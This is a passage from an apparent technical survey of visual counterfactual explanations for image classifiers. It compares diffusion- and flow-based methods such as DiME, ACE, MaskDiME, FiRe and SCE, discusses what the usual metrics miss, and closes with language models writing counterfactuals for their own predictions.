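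On faces, DiME and ACE both change the classifier's decision nearly every time. ImageNet photographs are harder. In results that Guo and colleagues collected from earlier papers, DiME never turned a sorrel horse into a zebra or the reverse, whereas DVCE succeeded 58% of the time and the better version of ACE 81%. For two breeds of cat, DVCE and ACE both succeeded at least 97% of the time, while DiME again never succeeded. Other researchers ran DiME and DVCE for these comparisons, so DiME's complete failure may partly reflect its settings.

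### What the usual measures miss

The flip rate, the percentage of edits that reach the target class, counts adversarial examples as successes. It also counts an edit that barely reaches the target class the same as one classified with high confidence.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how realistic a whole set of images is, with lower values being better. A standard vision network computes a list of features for each image, and the FID compares the average and spread of these features in the edited images with those in real ones. For a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the edited ones have 4 and 1.5, the FID is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

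Since reused pixels lower the FID, a method that returned every photograph unchanged would get a perfect score against the originals. Researchers therefore also report a split FID, which compares edits of one half of the photographs with the untouched other half. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality face photographs, DiME had an FID of 18.1 and one variant of ACE had 3.2. Their split FIDs were closer, at 27.7 and 20.2. Both measures describe the whole set, so a few badly distorted faces can go unnoticed. Neither uses the classifier, so a low FID isn't evidence that the edits explain its decisions.

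Researchers usually measure the size of a change as the average difference between the pixels of the original and edited images. This measure favours faint changes spread across the whole picture, which people may not notice, over a visible change to the mouth. For faces, they also use a face-recognition network to check whether the person still looks the same. The percentage of faces that pass this check no longer distinguishes the best methods, since most recent ones score 99% or 100%.

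The mean number of attributes changed relies on a network that recognises attributes such as glasses, makeup and raised cheekbones. A low number suggests a focused edit, but only among the attributes the network recognises. The measure can also penalise a natural edit, because a real smile raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth. If the classifier relies on both, an edit that changes only the mouth gets a better score but gives a less complete explanation. Another measure, the correlation difference, checks whether attributes change together as they do in the training data.

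Guo and colleagues acknowledge the more basic problem that no dataset records the correct counterfactual for an image. Researchers can measure whether an edit is valid, realistic and small, but cannot compare it with a known right answer.

### Smaller edits at lower cost

FastDiME, by Weng and colleagues, replaces DiME's repeated denoising with a one-step estimate. It puts the diffusion model's predicted noise into the first formula and solves for *x*, as in the example where 0.9 gave a clean pixel of 0.575. This is far quicker, but many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the estimate is close to their average, so the classifier tends to receive a blurry face instead of a noisy one.

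MaskDiME uses the same estimate but restricts where the image can change. At every step, it computes how strongly each pixel of the estimated clean image affects the classifier's score for the target class. When editing smiles, it lets the noisy image change only at the 5% of pixels with the strongest effect, plus a small margin. Everywhere else, it inserts the original photograph with the right amount of noise for that step. A smaller mask, covering at most half of those pixels, controls which changes appear in the clean image given to the classifier. The masks move as the face changes, whereas ACE chooses its region only once.

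Guo and colleagues added these parts one at a time and tested them on smiles in CelebA, a set of lower-resolution face photographs:

| Version | Flip rate (%) | FID | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step estimate only | 55.2 | 95.76 | 6.15 |
| With guidance eight times stronger | 100.0 | 15.94 | 5.71 |
| With a fixed mask as well | 99.7 | 4.21 | 2.98 |
| With moving masks instead | 100.0 | 0.71 | 2.78 |

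The second row shows why the flip rate is not enough on its own. Every edit changed the decision, but the faces had visible artefacts and nearly six attributes changed on average. Moving masks mostly fixed both problems while keeping the flip rate at 100%. But they preserved natural combinations of attributes less well than the best version of ACE, with a correlation difference of 2.41 for MaskDiME and 1.56 for ACE. Guo and colleagues warn that the gradients can be noisy for classifiers with many classes, which may misplace the mask.

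*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, argues that moving from noisy to clean causes problems, because early on there is so much noise that edits spread across the picture, and later there is too little for the mouth to change much. FiRe therefore stays at one noise level, mixing 60% of the photograph with 40% noise, and updates that noisy image up to 15 times. At each update, a different kind of generator, called Pixel Mean Flow, turns the noisy image into a clean one in one step, and the classifier's gradient passes back through this generator.

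FiRe keeps a region open for editing once it has selected it, so that a half-formed smile does not disappear when the mask moves. It also adjusts the strength of the guidance. At update *k*, counting from 0, the strength after the first update is

*η* · (*k*/14) · (0.85 − *p*)/0.85

where *p* is the classifier's probability for the target class. Halfway through, at *k* = 7, a probability of 0.34 gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the full strength. The method stops when *p* reaches 0.85. In tests on CelebA-HQ smiles, turning off this early stopping left the flip rate at 99.9% but raised the FID from 1.98 to 3.47 and the number of attributes changed from 1.22 to 1.42. Those additional changes were unnecessary for the decision, so stopping early improves minimality as well as appearance.

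FiRe changed the decision for 87% of the faces with 20% noise and for nearly all of them with 80%, but the higher noise level raised the FID to 12.6. On CelebA smiles, FiRe changed fewer attributes than MaskDiME (1.71 compared with 2.78), and their FIDs were almost the same.

FiRe took 6.4 minutes to explain 1,000 CelebA images, about a third of MaskDiME's time on the same hardware. But it first needed 20 hours of training on four GPUs, whereas MaskDiME reuses an existing diffusion model. Someone who already has that model would need to explain roughly 100,000 images before FiRe saved any time overall.

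### Flow matching

Flow matching trains a generator to move points along a path instead of predicting noise. In its simplest form, the path from a noise vector *z*₀ to an image's vector *z*₁ is a straight line:

*zₜ* = (1 − *t*) *z*₀ + *t* *z*₁

The velocity along this line is *z*₁ − *z*₀. For example, a number that is 1 in the noise and 0.5 in the image changes at a rate of −0.5 and is 0.75 halfway. A network learns to predict the velocity from the current point and time. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps. It can also follow the path backwards, from an image to noise.

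LeapFactual, the method from the previous section that moves vectors around a generator's latent space, runs the flow in both directions. To turn a digit that the classifier classifies as a 9 into a 7, it first runs the flow backwards with the label "9". Cao and colleagues call this lifting, and show that it removes information about the class while keeping the rest, such as the slant and thickness of the strokes. The method then runs the flow forwards with the label "7", which they call landing. Going all the way in both directions would replace the class information completely, so LeapFactual goes part of the way many times, blending a little of the 7 into the 9 each time, until the classifier's prediction changes.

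A second version continues past this point by making the landing steps slightly larger than the lifting steps. The classifier's boundary may be in the wrong place, so an image just beyond it may not belong to the target class. Cao and colleagues therefore call the images from this second version reliable counterfactuals. To test them, they trained a galaxy classifier on 20% of the available data, made counterfactuals from its training images, labelled them with the target class, and added them to the training data. Ordinary counterfactuals lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while reliable ones raised it to 82.4%. Training on all the original data gave 85.3%.

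The reliable images are therefore better training data, but not necessarily more faithful explanations. The classifier's prediction had already changed before the additional features appeared. If the classifier labels a poorly drawn 7 as a 7, a faithful counterfactual can be poorly drawn too. The polished version shows what a 7 should look like, but hides how small a change was enough to change the prediction.

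CLEAR applies classifier guidance to a latent flow. The flow's velocity *v* leads towards a realistic image, while the classifier's gradient gives a direction *u* towards the target class. When the two partly oppose each other, CLEAR splits *u* into parts parallel and perpendicular to *v*, and weakens only the parallel part, which opposes the flow. For example, if *v* is (1, 0) and *u* is (−0.28, 0.96), the cosine of the angle between them is −0.28. CLEAR divides 0.28 by 0.5 to get 0.56, and removes that share of the opposing part, which leaves (−0.12, 0.96). If the cosine were −0.5 or lower, it would remove the opposing part completely.

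In Zeng and colleagues' test on CelebA-HQ smiles, keeping all the guidance that opposed the generator gave an FID of 4.47 and a flip rate of 99.7%, removing all of it gave 3.66 and 95.6%, and CLEAR's partial removal gave 2.18 and 99.6%. They found that CLEAR typically kept 83% to 89% of the opposing part. The lower flip rate after full removal suggests that some opposing guidance is necessary to change the decision. If the classifier relies on something that rarely appears in real photographs, one would expect to find it in this opposing part, so weakening that part could make the picture more natural but hide a flaw in the classifier.

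CounterFlow starts its flow from the pixels of the query instead of from noise, and moves directly to a counterfactual. During training, it pairs each image with the nearest image in the same batch that the classifier puts in the target class, measuring distance in an autoencoder's latent space. These pairs resemble the nearest unlike neighbours described earlier, except that the distance comes from a separate network. The flow learns to turn the first image in each pair into the second, and a second term in the loss rewards steps that make the classifier more confident of the target class. Explaining an image then requires only one pass along the learned path, but because training uses the classifier's outputs, a new classifier would need a new flow.

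### A concept layer inside the generator

C-VCE, the method of Oueslati and colleagues, avoids guiding the image with a classifier that cannot handle noise. It adds a concept layer to the diffusion model itself, in the middle of the network that predicts the noise. This layer first estimates the probability of concepts such as "smiling" and "young" from the noisy latent image. To make a counterfactual, the user switches a concept on or off, and the rest of the network predicts the noise on that basis. The method exaggerates the difference this makes:

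*ε̂* = (1 + *w*) · *e*(*xₜ*, new concepts) − *w* · *e*(*xₜ*, estimated concepts)

With *w* = 3, predictions of 0.4 and 0.5 for the same point give 4 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.1. A mask limits this change to part of the image, and C-VCE pulls the rest back towards the original.

These pictures are best understood as explanations of the generator's concept layer, though this is not obvious. Oueslati and colleagues write that they build the classifier into the generator, but their diagram uses an external classifier to choose the mask, and an external classifier also determines the flip rate. The concept layer learned from the dataset's labels, not from the external classifier's answers. So the external classifier influences where the picture changes, while the generator and its concepts determine what appears there. A picture that also changes the external classifier's decision is a valid counterfactual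 for that classifier, but it may not reflect the features the classifier normally relies on.

Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to photographs of women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that works in latent space, changed the external classifier's answer in 75% of cases, and C-VCE did so in only 1%. They regard C-VCE's low rate as a strength because it is consistent with the patterns in the data. But it is a weakness for auditing the external classifier. L-DVCE's pictures show that added facial hair can lead the classifier to detect a beard on a woman, which an auditor using only C-VCE would miss.

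For smiles, the two methods were closer. C-VCE changed the decision for 97.9% of the faces and L-DVCE for 99.8%, but C-VCE's average pixel change was 31% smaller. A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's images and 3.8% of L-DVCE's, which suggests that C-VCE badly distorted fewer faces.

### Quality and computing time

Speeds from different papers are hard to combine. Guo and colleagues' figures imply that FastDiME is about 12 times faster than DiME, Sevellec and colleagues report about 20 times, and the results below imply more than 100 times. These results come from *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, in which Bender and Morik (2026) ran five methods on the same type of GPU, each with the largest batch that fit in memory.

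The classifier, a ResNet-18, was trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs in which gender and hair colour almost always went together. The first column of numbers is a version of the non-adversarial rate mentioned earlier. It gives the percentage of edits that changed the decisions of both the classifier and a second network trained to imitate it. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors, averaged over groups, that disappeared after retraining using the counterfactuals.

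| Method | Confirmed flips (%) | Gain (%) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 20.0 | 18.3 | 0.01 |
| ACE | 26.5 | 19.9 | 0.01 |
| FastDiME | 12.0 | −5.6 | 1.25 |
| SCE | 92.0 | 23.4 | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 42.0 | 20.4 | 12.04 |

DiME and ACE needed about 100 seconds per image, and most of their edits failed the stricter test. FastDiME was much faster, but retraining with its images made the classifier worse. The smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), which also uses a diffusion model, had by far the most confirmed flips and took 50 seconds per image. Bender helped develop both SCE and DiDAE, so an independent comparison would be useful.

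DiDAE, Bender and Morik's new method, is fast because it calculates each edit with a formula, using a linear classifier in place of the ResNet-18. It encodes each photograph with CLIP's image encoder and fits the linear classifier to these encodings so that its predictions match the ResNet-18's as closely as possible. If the linear classifier's score is 0.5, for example, DiDAE moves the encoding along a chosen direction until the score is −0.5. A diffusion model then turns the new encoding into a picture, with no gradients and no repeated runs of the ResNet-18. The edit therefore explains the linear classifier, and it explains the ResNet-18 only where the two agree for the same reasons.

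## Whether generated images reveal the classifier or the generator

A counterfactual made with a generator depends on more than the classifier. Kelly and colleagues, whose own method needs no generator, list three things that a visible change can reflect:

- The classifier: the change helps to move the image across the decision boundary.
- The generator: the change accompanies another one because the two go together in the generator's training data.
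- The search: the algorithm happened to stop at this image, and a slightly different start would have led to another.

A generated image alone does not show whether the classifier or the generator is responsible for a particular change. Running the classifier on the image confirms only that all the changes together alter the decision.

### Undoing each edit separately

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a woman "blond", and a generator produces a counterfactual in which she has dark hair and a beard. The generator may have added the beard only because few people in its training data have both blond hair and a beard. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* reports that the label for blond hair in CelebA correlates with "female", "heavy makeup" and "attractive". A method that takes the most direct route across the decision boundary in latent space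 can therefore change hair, makeup and gender together.

To find out which change mattered, one can undo each change separately and rerun the classifier. The table gives invented probabilities of "blond" for four possible classifiers.

| Image | Uses hair | Uses beard | Either change is enough | Both changes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond, no beard (query) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
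| Dark, beard (counterfactual) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Dark, no beard (beard undone) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Blond, beard (hair undone) | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The counterfactual is valid for all four classifiers, but the beard is irrelevant to the one that uses only hair. In the column for "either change is enough", undoing only one change leaves the answer at "not blond". This could give the impression that neither change mattered, when each is enough by itself.

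The test requires a picture of a blond person with a beard, which the generator may be unable to draw well. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used a test set of 20,260 CelebA faces, but the smallest of the four groups formed by hair colour and gender, presumably blond men, had only 165. Pasting the original pixels back over the beard avoids using the generator, but it can leave edges that also affect the classifier. It also fails when two changes overlap, as makeup and a beard do. Testing every combination takes four images for two changes and 1,024 for ten.

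*Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) proposes a causal generator, which would change an attribute along with whatever that attribute affects. An ordinary generator reproduces whatever occurs together in the data. Dyeing someone's hair does not make a beard grow, for example, so a causal generator would change the hair color without adding a beard. However, someone has to supply the causal model, and it describes the world rather than the classifier. A genuine smile raises the cheeks, so a causal generator would change both the mouth and the cheeks. One would still have to undo each change separately to learn which the classifier uses.

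DiDAE tries to avoid the problem by moving an image along one direction of latent space at a time, chosen from a dictionary in which each entry ideally corresponds to one visible attribute. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* extends the method and ranks the entries by how many edits change the real classifier's decision and also demonstrably change the intended attribute. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, the dominant entry in the photographs was "trains", which reveals nothing about the decision. The ranking instead put the body of the car first, followed by railway tracks, with 40 confirmed changes of decision, and graffiti. The edited pictures also showed that the automatic label "tracks" was too broad, because the classifier was responding to a central view down a receding track, not to rails anywhere in the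 picture.

### Keeping the generator and changing the classifier

Another test is to explain two classifiers with the same generator. If one relies on an attribute and the other does not, the explanations should differ. They did when Feghahati and colleagues compared classifiers that had learned the digit 8 to different degrees.

*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) applies this test to DiVE, a method that searches a generator's latent space, using two smile classifiers, only one of which was biased by gender. For each classifier, the paper calculates the share of valid counterfactuals in which the person's gender had changed. It compares this share with the classifier's measured bias, because a classifier that relies on gender only some of the time should not produce a change of gender every time. Earlier work had instead preferred methods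 with the highest share for the biased classifier and the lowest for the unbiased one. By the paper's measure, DiVE detected the bias better than an earlier method, progressive exaggeration. DiVE's generator had not learned from the biased data, so the association between gender and smiling could not have come from the generator.

### Artefacts the generator cannot draw

A generator can also hide the feature that most affects the classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier scores faces as 3 × *tag* + 2 × *smile* − 3.5, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and labels a face "smiling" if the score is positive. The tag is a copyright mark that happened to appear on most smiling faces in the training data. A smiling face with a tag scores 1.5. Removing the tag would lower the score to −1.5, and removing the smile instead would lower it to −0.5.

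A generator trained on faces without tags can remove only the smile. The resulting counterfactual is valid, realistic and reassuring, but it hides the tag's stronger influence. If the classifier relied even more on the tag, with a score of 4 × *tag* + 2 × *smile* − 3, removing the smile would leave the score at 1 and the search would fail. That failure would be less misleading because it would at least suggest that something is missing, but anyone who looks only at successful counterfactuals would miss it.

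*Explaining in Style* deals with this by including the classifier in the generator's training. A simpler precaution is to train the generator on the classifier's training data, as Delzer and Bender did. Their generator could learn to draw the watermark they had added to the faces. But in one version of their data, 98% of the faces in each class had the kind of watermark typical of that class, so the generator could also learn to change the smile and the watermark together. Reducing one error therefore makes the other more likely, and the undoing test is still necessary. Someone who already suspects a particular artefact can add it to real photographs by hand, without a generator, as Boreiko and colleagues did with the iStockphoto watermark.

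### Realistic changes that are still adversarial

Even if the generator draws everything accurately, the search can exploit a quirk of the classifier. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a classifier's score can have small irregularities even among realistic images. Staying on the data manifold therefore does not rule out adversarial examples.

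Suppose seven realistic faces have progressively narrower smiles, and the classifier answers "smiling" when the score is above zero:

| Face | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Average with both neighbours | – | 1.5 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 0.67 | −0.67 | – |

A search for the smallest change from face 0 stops at face 2, where the smile has barely narrowed. That counterfactual is valid and looks real, but the dip around it reveals little about how the classifier treats smiles. The averaged score falls steadily and doesn't become negative until face 5, where the difference is easier to see.

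Bender and colleagues also object to treating the smallest change as the best one. If a face is close to the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", a faint mixture of unrelated pixel changes may move it across. They would rather change the mouth decisively and leave everything else alone. They prefer a poor-quality image that correctly shows what the classifier uses to a high-quality one that does not.

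### The smooth counterfactual explorer

The smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), which Bender and colleagues propose as a remedy, follows a smoothed version of the classifier's score. Averaging over all the neighbours of an image would take too long, so SCE trains a second network to imitate the classifier and uses that network's gradients. It works as follows:

1. Train a copy to reproduce the classifier's outputs on altered images, including blends of two images and images with adversarial changes. The copy also has smoother activation functions than an ordinary network.
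2. Add noise to the current image, remove it with a diffusion model, and run the copy on the result. Pass the copy's gradient back through the denoising steps, which weakens the parts that would make the image unrealistic, and change the image accordingly.
3. Discard changes that repeat an earlier counterfactual for the same query.
4. Restore the original pixels in some regions, so that the remaining change is concentrated in a few places. ACE does this only after its search has ended.
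5. Run the original classifier. If its score has crossed the threshold, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Blocking repeated changes forces SCE to look for different explanations. In the paper's illustration, a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. One counterfactual removes the bow tie. The next can't change the bow tie again, so it removes the hat. In practice, SCE usually finds only one or two distinct counterfactuals per image.

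For the blond-hair classifier, SCE produced some counterfactuals by changing the hair colour and others by altering features that distinguish men from women. If altering those features alone changes the decision, that is much better evidence that the classifier uses gender than a single picture with both dark hair and a beard. For the smile classifier, one counterfactual had heavy makeup covering the smile, while another had a black outline around the face and an unchanged mouth.

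This separation works only for features in different parts of the image. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, which Bender also co-wrote, SCE's mechanisms for concentrating and varying the changes fail when features overlap, for example when one affects the whole image. A pink tint and a spot on the skin would therefore be hard to separate.

### Tests against known shortcuts

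Bender and colleagues compared SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME. For some of the tests, they built a shortcut into the data so that they would know what to look for:

- They added a copyright tag to the CelebA faces that went together with smiling.
- They made artificial images of a small square on a plain background. The correct label depended on the brightness of the square, but the brightness of the background went together with it, and the classifier learned to use the background.
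- They selected microscope images of tissue from the Camelyon17 dataset so that malignancy went together with the hospital the image came from.

Their main measure of fidelity was the non-adversarial rate, the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the decision of a newly trained copy of the classifier. This rate ignores failed searches. Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, a paper on molecules and other graphs, therefore also count the counterfactuals that change both decisions as a share of all attempts. Multiplying the flip rates for images by the non-adversarial rates gives the same measure, in percent:

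| Task and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, ResNet-18 | 97 | 91 | 78 | 75 |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 41 | 59 | 39 | 89 |
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 19 | 11 | 9 | 94 |
| Smile with tag, vision transformer | 32 | 14 | 8 | 42 |
| Square, ResNet-18 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 96 |
| Tissue, ResNet-18 | 16 | 41 | 47 | 53 |

SCE came last on ordinary smiles, changing the decision for only 81% of the faces while the others changed it for at least 99%. It came first on everything else, often by a wide margin. But the test probably favours SCE, because SCE's counterfactuals follow the gradients of one imitation of the classifier and the test checks whether they also work on another imitation.

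Checking which feature changed is more direct. Bender and colleagues compared how often the counterfactuals changed the dominant feature with how often that feature actually dominated, so a score of 100 means the two rates match. For the squares, SCE scored 104, ACE 37, FastDiME 7 and DiME 0. DiME changed the classifier's decision for about a third of these images, but by this measure never by changing the background, so a user could easily have concluded that the classifier relied on the square. On the tissue images, SCE and FastDiME both scored about 65, while ACE scored 13 and DiME 2. On the tagged faces with the ResNet-18, FastDiME scored 87 and SCE 82.

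The last test was whether the counterfactuals helped repair the classifier. A simulated user with access to the right answers labelled the edited images, and the researchers retrained the classifier with them. The gain is again the share of errors that retraining removed, measured here on test images without the built-in correlation. If accuracy rose from 60% to 90%, for example, the gain would be 30/40, or 75%.

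| Shortcut and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, ResNet-18 | 37.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 69.6 |
| Tag, vision transformer | 16.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 30.9 |
| Background of the square, ResNet-18 | 0.0 | 9.3 | −3.3 | 93.4 |
| Hospital, ResNet-18 | 7.0 | −3.8 | 16.3 | 22.0 |

The researchers also tested SCE on the squares with one part removed at a time. Without the smoothed copy, the flip rate fell from 100% to 2%, probably because the search got stuck where the original score was flat or had a local dip. Without the diffusion model, only 41% of the successful counterfactuals also worked on the new copy, compared with 96% with it. Forcing the counterfactuals to differ mattered much less for repair, raising the gain from 89.9% to 93.4%. The difference may have been small because there was only one shortcut to find.

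### What is lost by using a copy

SCE stops only when the original classifier's score crosses the threshold, so its finished counterfactuals are valid for that classifier. But the copy's gradient determines the direction of every step, and the final check cannot show whether the original classifier responded to all the changes.

Suppose the original classifier gives an image of a blond woman a score of 2.4. Darkening her hair completely would lower the score by 3 points, and adding a beard would not change it. The copy is slightly wrong, and its score falls by 2 points for dark hair and 1 point for a beard. The search follows the copy's gradient, so it changes the hair twice as fast as the beard. The original classifier's score reaches zero when the hair is 80% darker and the beard is 40% grown. The counterfactual passes the check, and the user sees a beard that had no effect on that score.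 Restoring the original chin and rerunning the original classifier would reveal this, because the score would not change.

The smoothed copy can also miss a fine texture that the original classifier responds to, in which case nothing leads the search to change that texture. The search may still find another way across the decision boundary and produce a valid counterfactual that doesn't reveal the classifier's sensitivity to the texture. Ignoring such a fragile sensitivity is mostly a benefit for a user who wants to know how the classifier generally behaves, but it may be the most important thing to find for an auditor looking for ways the classifier could fail.

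Smoothing also doesn't remove every adversarial example. In the series of seven faces, a search that followed the averaged score one face at a time would still stop at face 2, where the original score is negative. With real images, which can change in many directions, smoothed gradients are less likely to lead into a narrow dip. Requiring the original score to fall well below zero would also help. With a threshold of −0.75, the search through the seven faces would continue to face 5.

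### Convincing counterfactuals without a classifier

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) uses no classifier. The method starts with two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours, and a GAN that can generate both. An encoder turns each scan into a latent vector, and another network splits this vector into two parts that add up to the original. The common part should contain what all the scans share, and the salient part should contain only what is specific to scans with tumours.

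Two other networks help keep the parts separate during training. One learns to predict from the common part whether the scan has a tumour, and the other learns to predict the salient part from the common part. The splitting network learns to make both predictions fail. To add a tumour to a healthy scan, the method combines the healthy scan's common part with the salient part of a scan that has a tumour. To remove a tumour, it leaves out the salient part. A final step restores fine detail.

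He and Gori then ran a separately trained tumour classifier on the results. As before, a lower FID means more realistic images.

| Method | Decision changed, tumour added (%) | FID, tumour added | Decision changed, tumour removed (%) | FID, tumour removed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a classifier | 95.3 | 27.5 | 91.4 | 37.5 | 0.25 |
| ACE | 97.7 | 38.6 | 89.5 | 39.4 | 21 |
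| DiME | 94.7 | 38.4 | 74.1 | 48.8 | 294 |
| FastDiME | 90.5 | 32.4 | 69.6 | 51.4 | 16 |

The method that used no information about the classifier made the most realistic images and changed the classifier's decision about as often as the best of the other methods. Any competent tumour classifier should detect a convincing tumour, so realism and a high flip rate, even together, are no evidence that a counterfactual reflects how a particular classifier decides. The method would produce the same image for every classifier, so it would fail the test of explaining two different classifiers with one generator.

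Suppose a scanner left a small mark on every scan with a tumour. The salient part would probably include both the tumour and the mark. A classifier that used only the mark and one that used only the tumour would then both change their decisions when that part changed, so a user could not tell the two classifiers apart.

He and Gori see independence from the classifier as a strength, because guidance from a classifier can produce edits that follow its shortcuts instead of realistic differences in the data. That is a good reason to prefer their method for showing what a disease looks like, but someone trying to explain the classifier would most want to see those shortcuts. ACE also changed the query image much less when adding tumours, with an average pixel change of 0.003, compared with 0.021 for the classifier-free method. Classifier-free images would be a useful baseline in any test of counterfactuals,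 because their results cannot be due to information about the classifier.

### Repairing classifiers with counterfactuals

Delzer and Bender tested whether counterfactuals help repair classifiers when data are scarce. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with eight in each of the rarest groups. They compared four other repair methods with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which uses SCE.

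CFKD makes counterfactuals for every image and has a teacher judge them. Suppose the classifier changes its prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" after SCE makes the watermark bolder. The teacher still labels the image "not smiling", so CFKD adds it to the training data with that label. With enough such images, the watermark becomes a worse predictor of the label. If SCE draws a real smile instead, the teacher agrees with the new prediction and CFKD discards the image.

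The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the four combinations of class and shortcut. Both classes have a rare combination in the symmetric datasets, but only one does in the asymmetric datasets.

| Dataset | Before repair | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smile, symmetric | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
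| Smile, asymmetric | 59.4 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 83.9 |

CFKD was best on six of the nine datasets. Unlike the other methods, it did not require information about which images contained the shortcut. But it needed a teacher, which in the experiments was a network trained on data without the shortcut. The other methods had no such network. Bender helped develop both SCE and CFKD, so the study is not an independent test of them.

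On the asymmetric tissue data, CFKD brought no improvement, and accuracy on the worst of the four groups fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The edited images looked plausible to them and did not seem adversarial. Some edits changed the structure of the cells and others mainly the colour, but the researchers lacked the expert knowledge of tissue images to judge whether these were the right changes.

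The successes are good evidence that the counterfactuals contained useful images, but weaker evidence that they explained the classifier's decisions. When a dataset has only eight images of a rare group, adding almost any well-labelled images of that group might help. One could check this by giving images made without the classifier to the same teacher and comparing the gains.

### When a small change misleads the search

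*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a counterfactual can depend on the search that finds it. The paper studies methods that improve a counterfactual step by step, including the one by Wachter and colleagues. Such a search is like walking downhill to the bottom of the nearest valley. If there are several valleys, a slightly different starting point can lead to a much more distant counterfactual, even though the classifier is the same.

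The researchers trained classifiers to exploit this. In their loan example, an auditor would find that rejected men and women need similar changes to be approved. But if someone alters a man's age by half a year, the search finds a much easier change for him. The researchers optimised a small alteration and the classifier's weights together, rewarding accurate predictions, equally distant counterfactuals for both groups, and much closer ones for one group after the alteration. On loan and violent-crime data, the alteration made the counterfactuals 2 to 20 times closer for the favoured group, without reducing accuracy.

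All these counterfactuals can be valid, but assuming that the search has found the closest one is misleading. Adding noise to the starting point, letting the search change fewer features and using a simpler classifier all made the explanations more stable.

Slack and colleagues used tabular data and classifiers built to deceive. In their two-part illustration, the searches on an ordinary classifier reached the same counterfactual with and without the alteration. Their results therefore do not show how often an alteration changes the counterfactual by accident, or whether this happens with images. But searches for image counterfactuals also follow gradients through complicated functions, so they are worth repeating with slightly altered queries and different random noise. A change that appears only once may well be an accident of the search, but even one that keeps appearing could come from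 the generator, which can be checked by undoing the change.

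## Language models that write counterfactuals for their own predictions

Most methods for images pair a classifier with a separate generator, but a large language model can do both jobs. It can label a film review "negative" and then rewrite the review into one it would have labelled "positive". The explanation may still be unfaithful even though one network does both jobs, because the model may write what people usually say about good films, whether or not this reflects how it reached its own answer.

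### From a prediction to a tested edit

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, illustrate the procedure with a one-sentence review, "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience":

1. The model classifies the review as negative.
2. The researchers tell the model to change the review as little as possible so that the classifier would predict "positive". It writes: "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising."
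3. The model classifies the new review in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation with no record of the first two steps. If it answers "positive", the counterfactual is valid.

The fresh context matters because the earlier conversation reveals which answer the edit should produce. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) found in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* that keeping that conversation in the context can bias the final classification.

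A counterfactual can be valid even if the model's original answer is wrong. In another of Kalyvas and colleagues' examples, the model answers that "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" follows from "An animal is running outside". That is wrong, since the animal could be a horse. The model then changes "An animal" to "A cat", and its answer changes to "no".

Earlier work used a separate model as the editor. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The user can specify the kind of change, such as a negation or a deletion, and where in the sentence to make it. Polyjuice can turn "It is great for kids" into "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one". It generates these variants without running the classifier, and the user picks the useful ones afterwards.

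Variants that change the classifier's answer are valid counterfactuals, but the others can be informative too. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a classifier still labels a sentence positive after "kids" changes to "no one". A search only for variants that change the answer would miss this error. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) objects that the classifier in this approach only filters the examples and does not help write them. A language model editing its own input could, in principle, use whatever it has learned about its own decisions to guide the edit.

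### A test with a known answer

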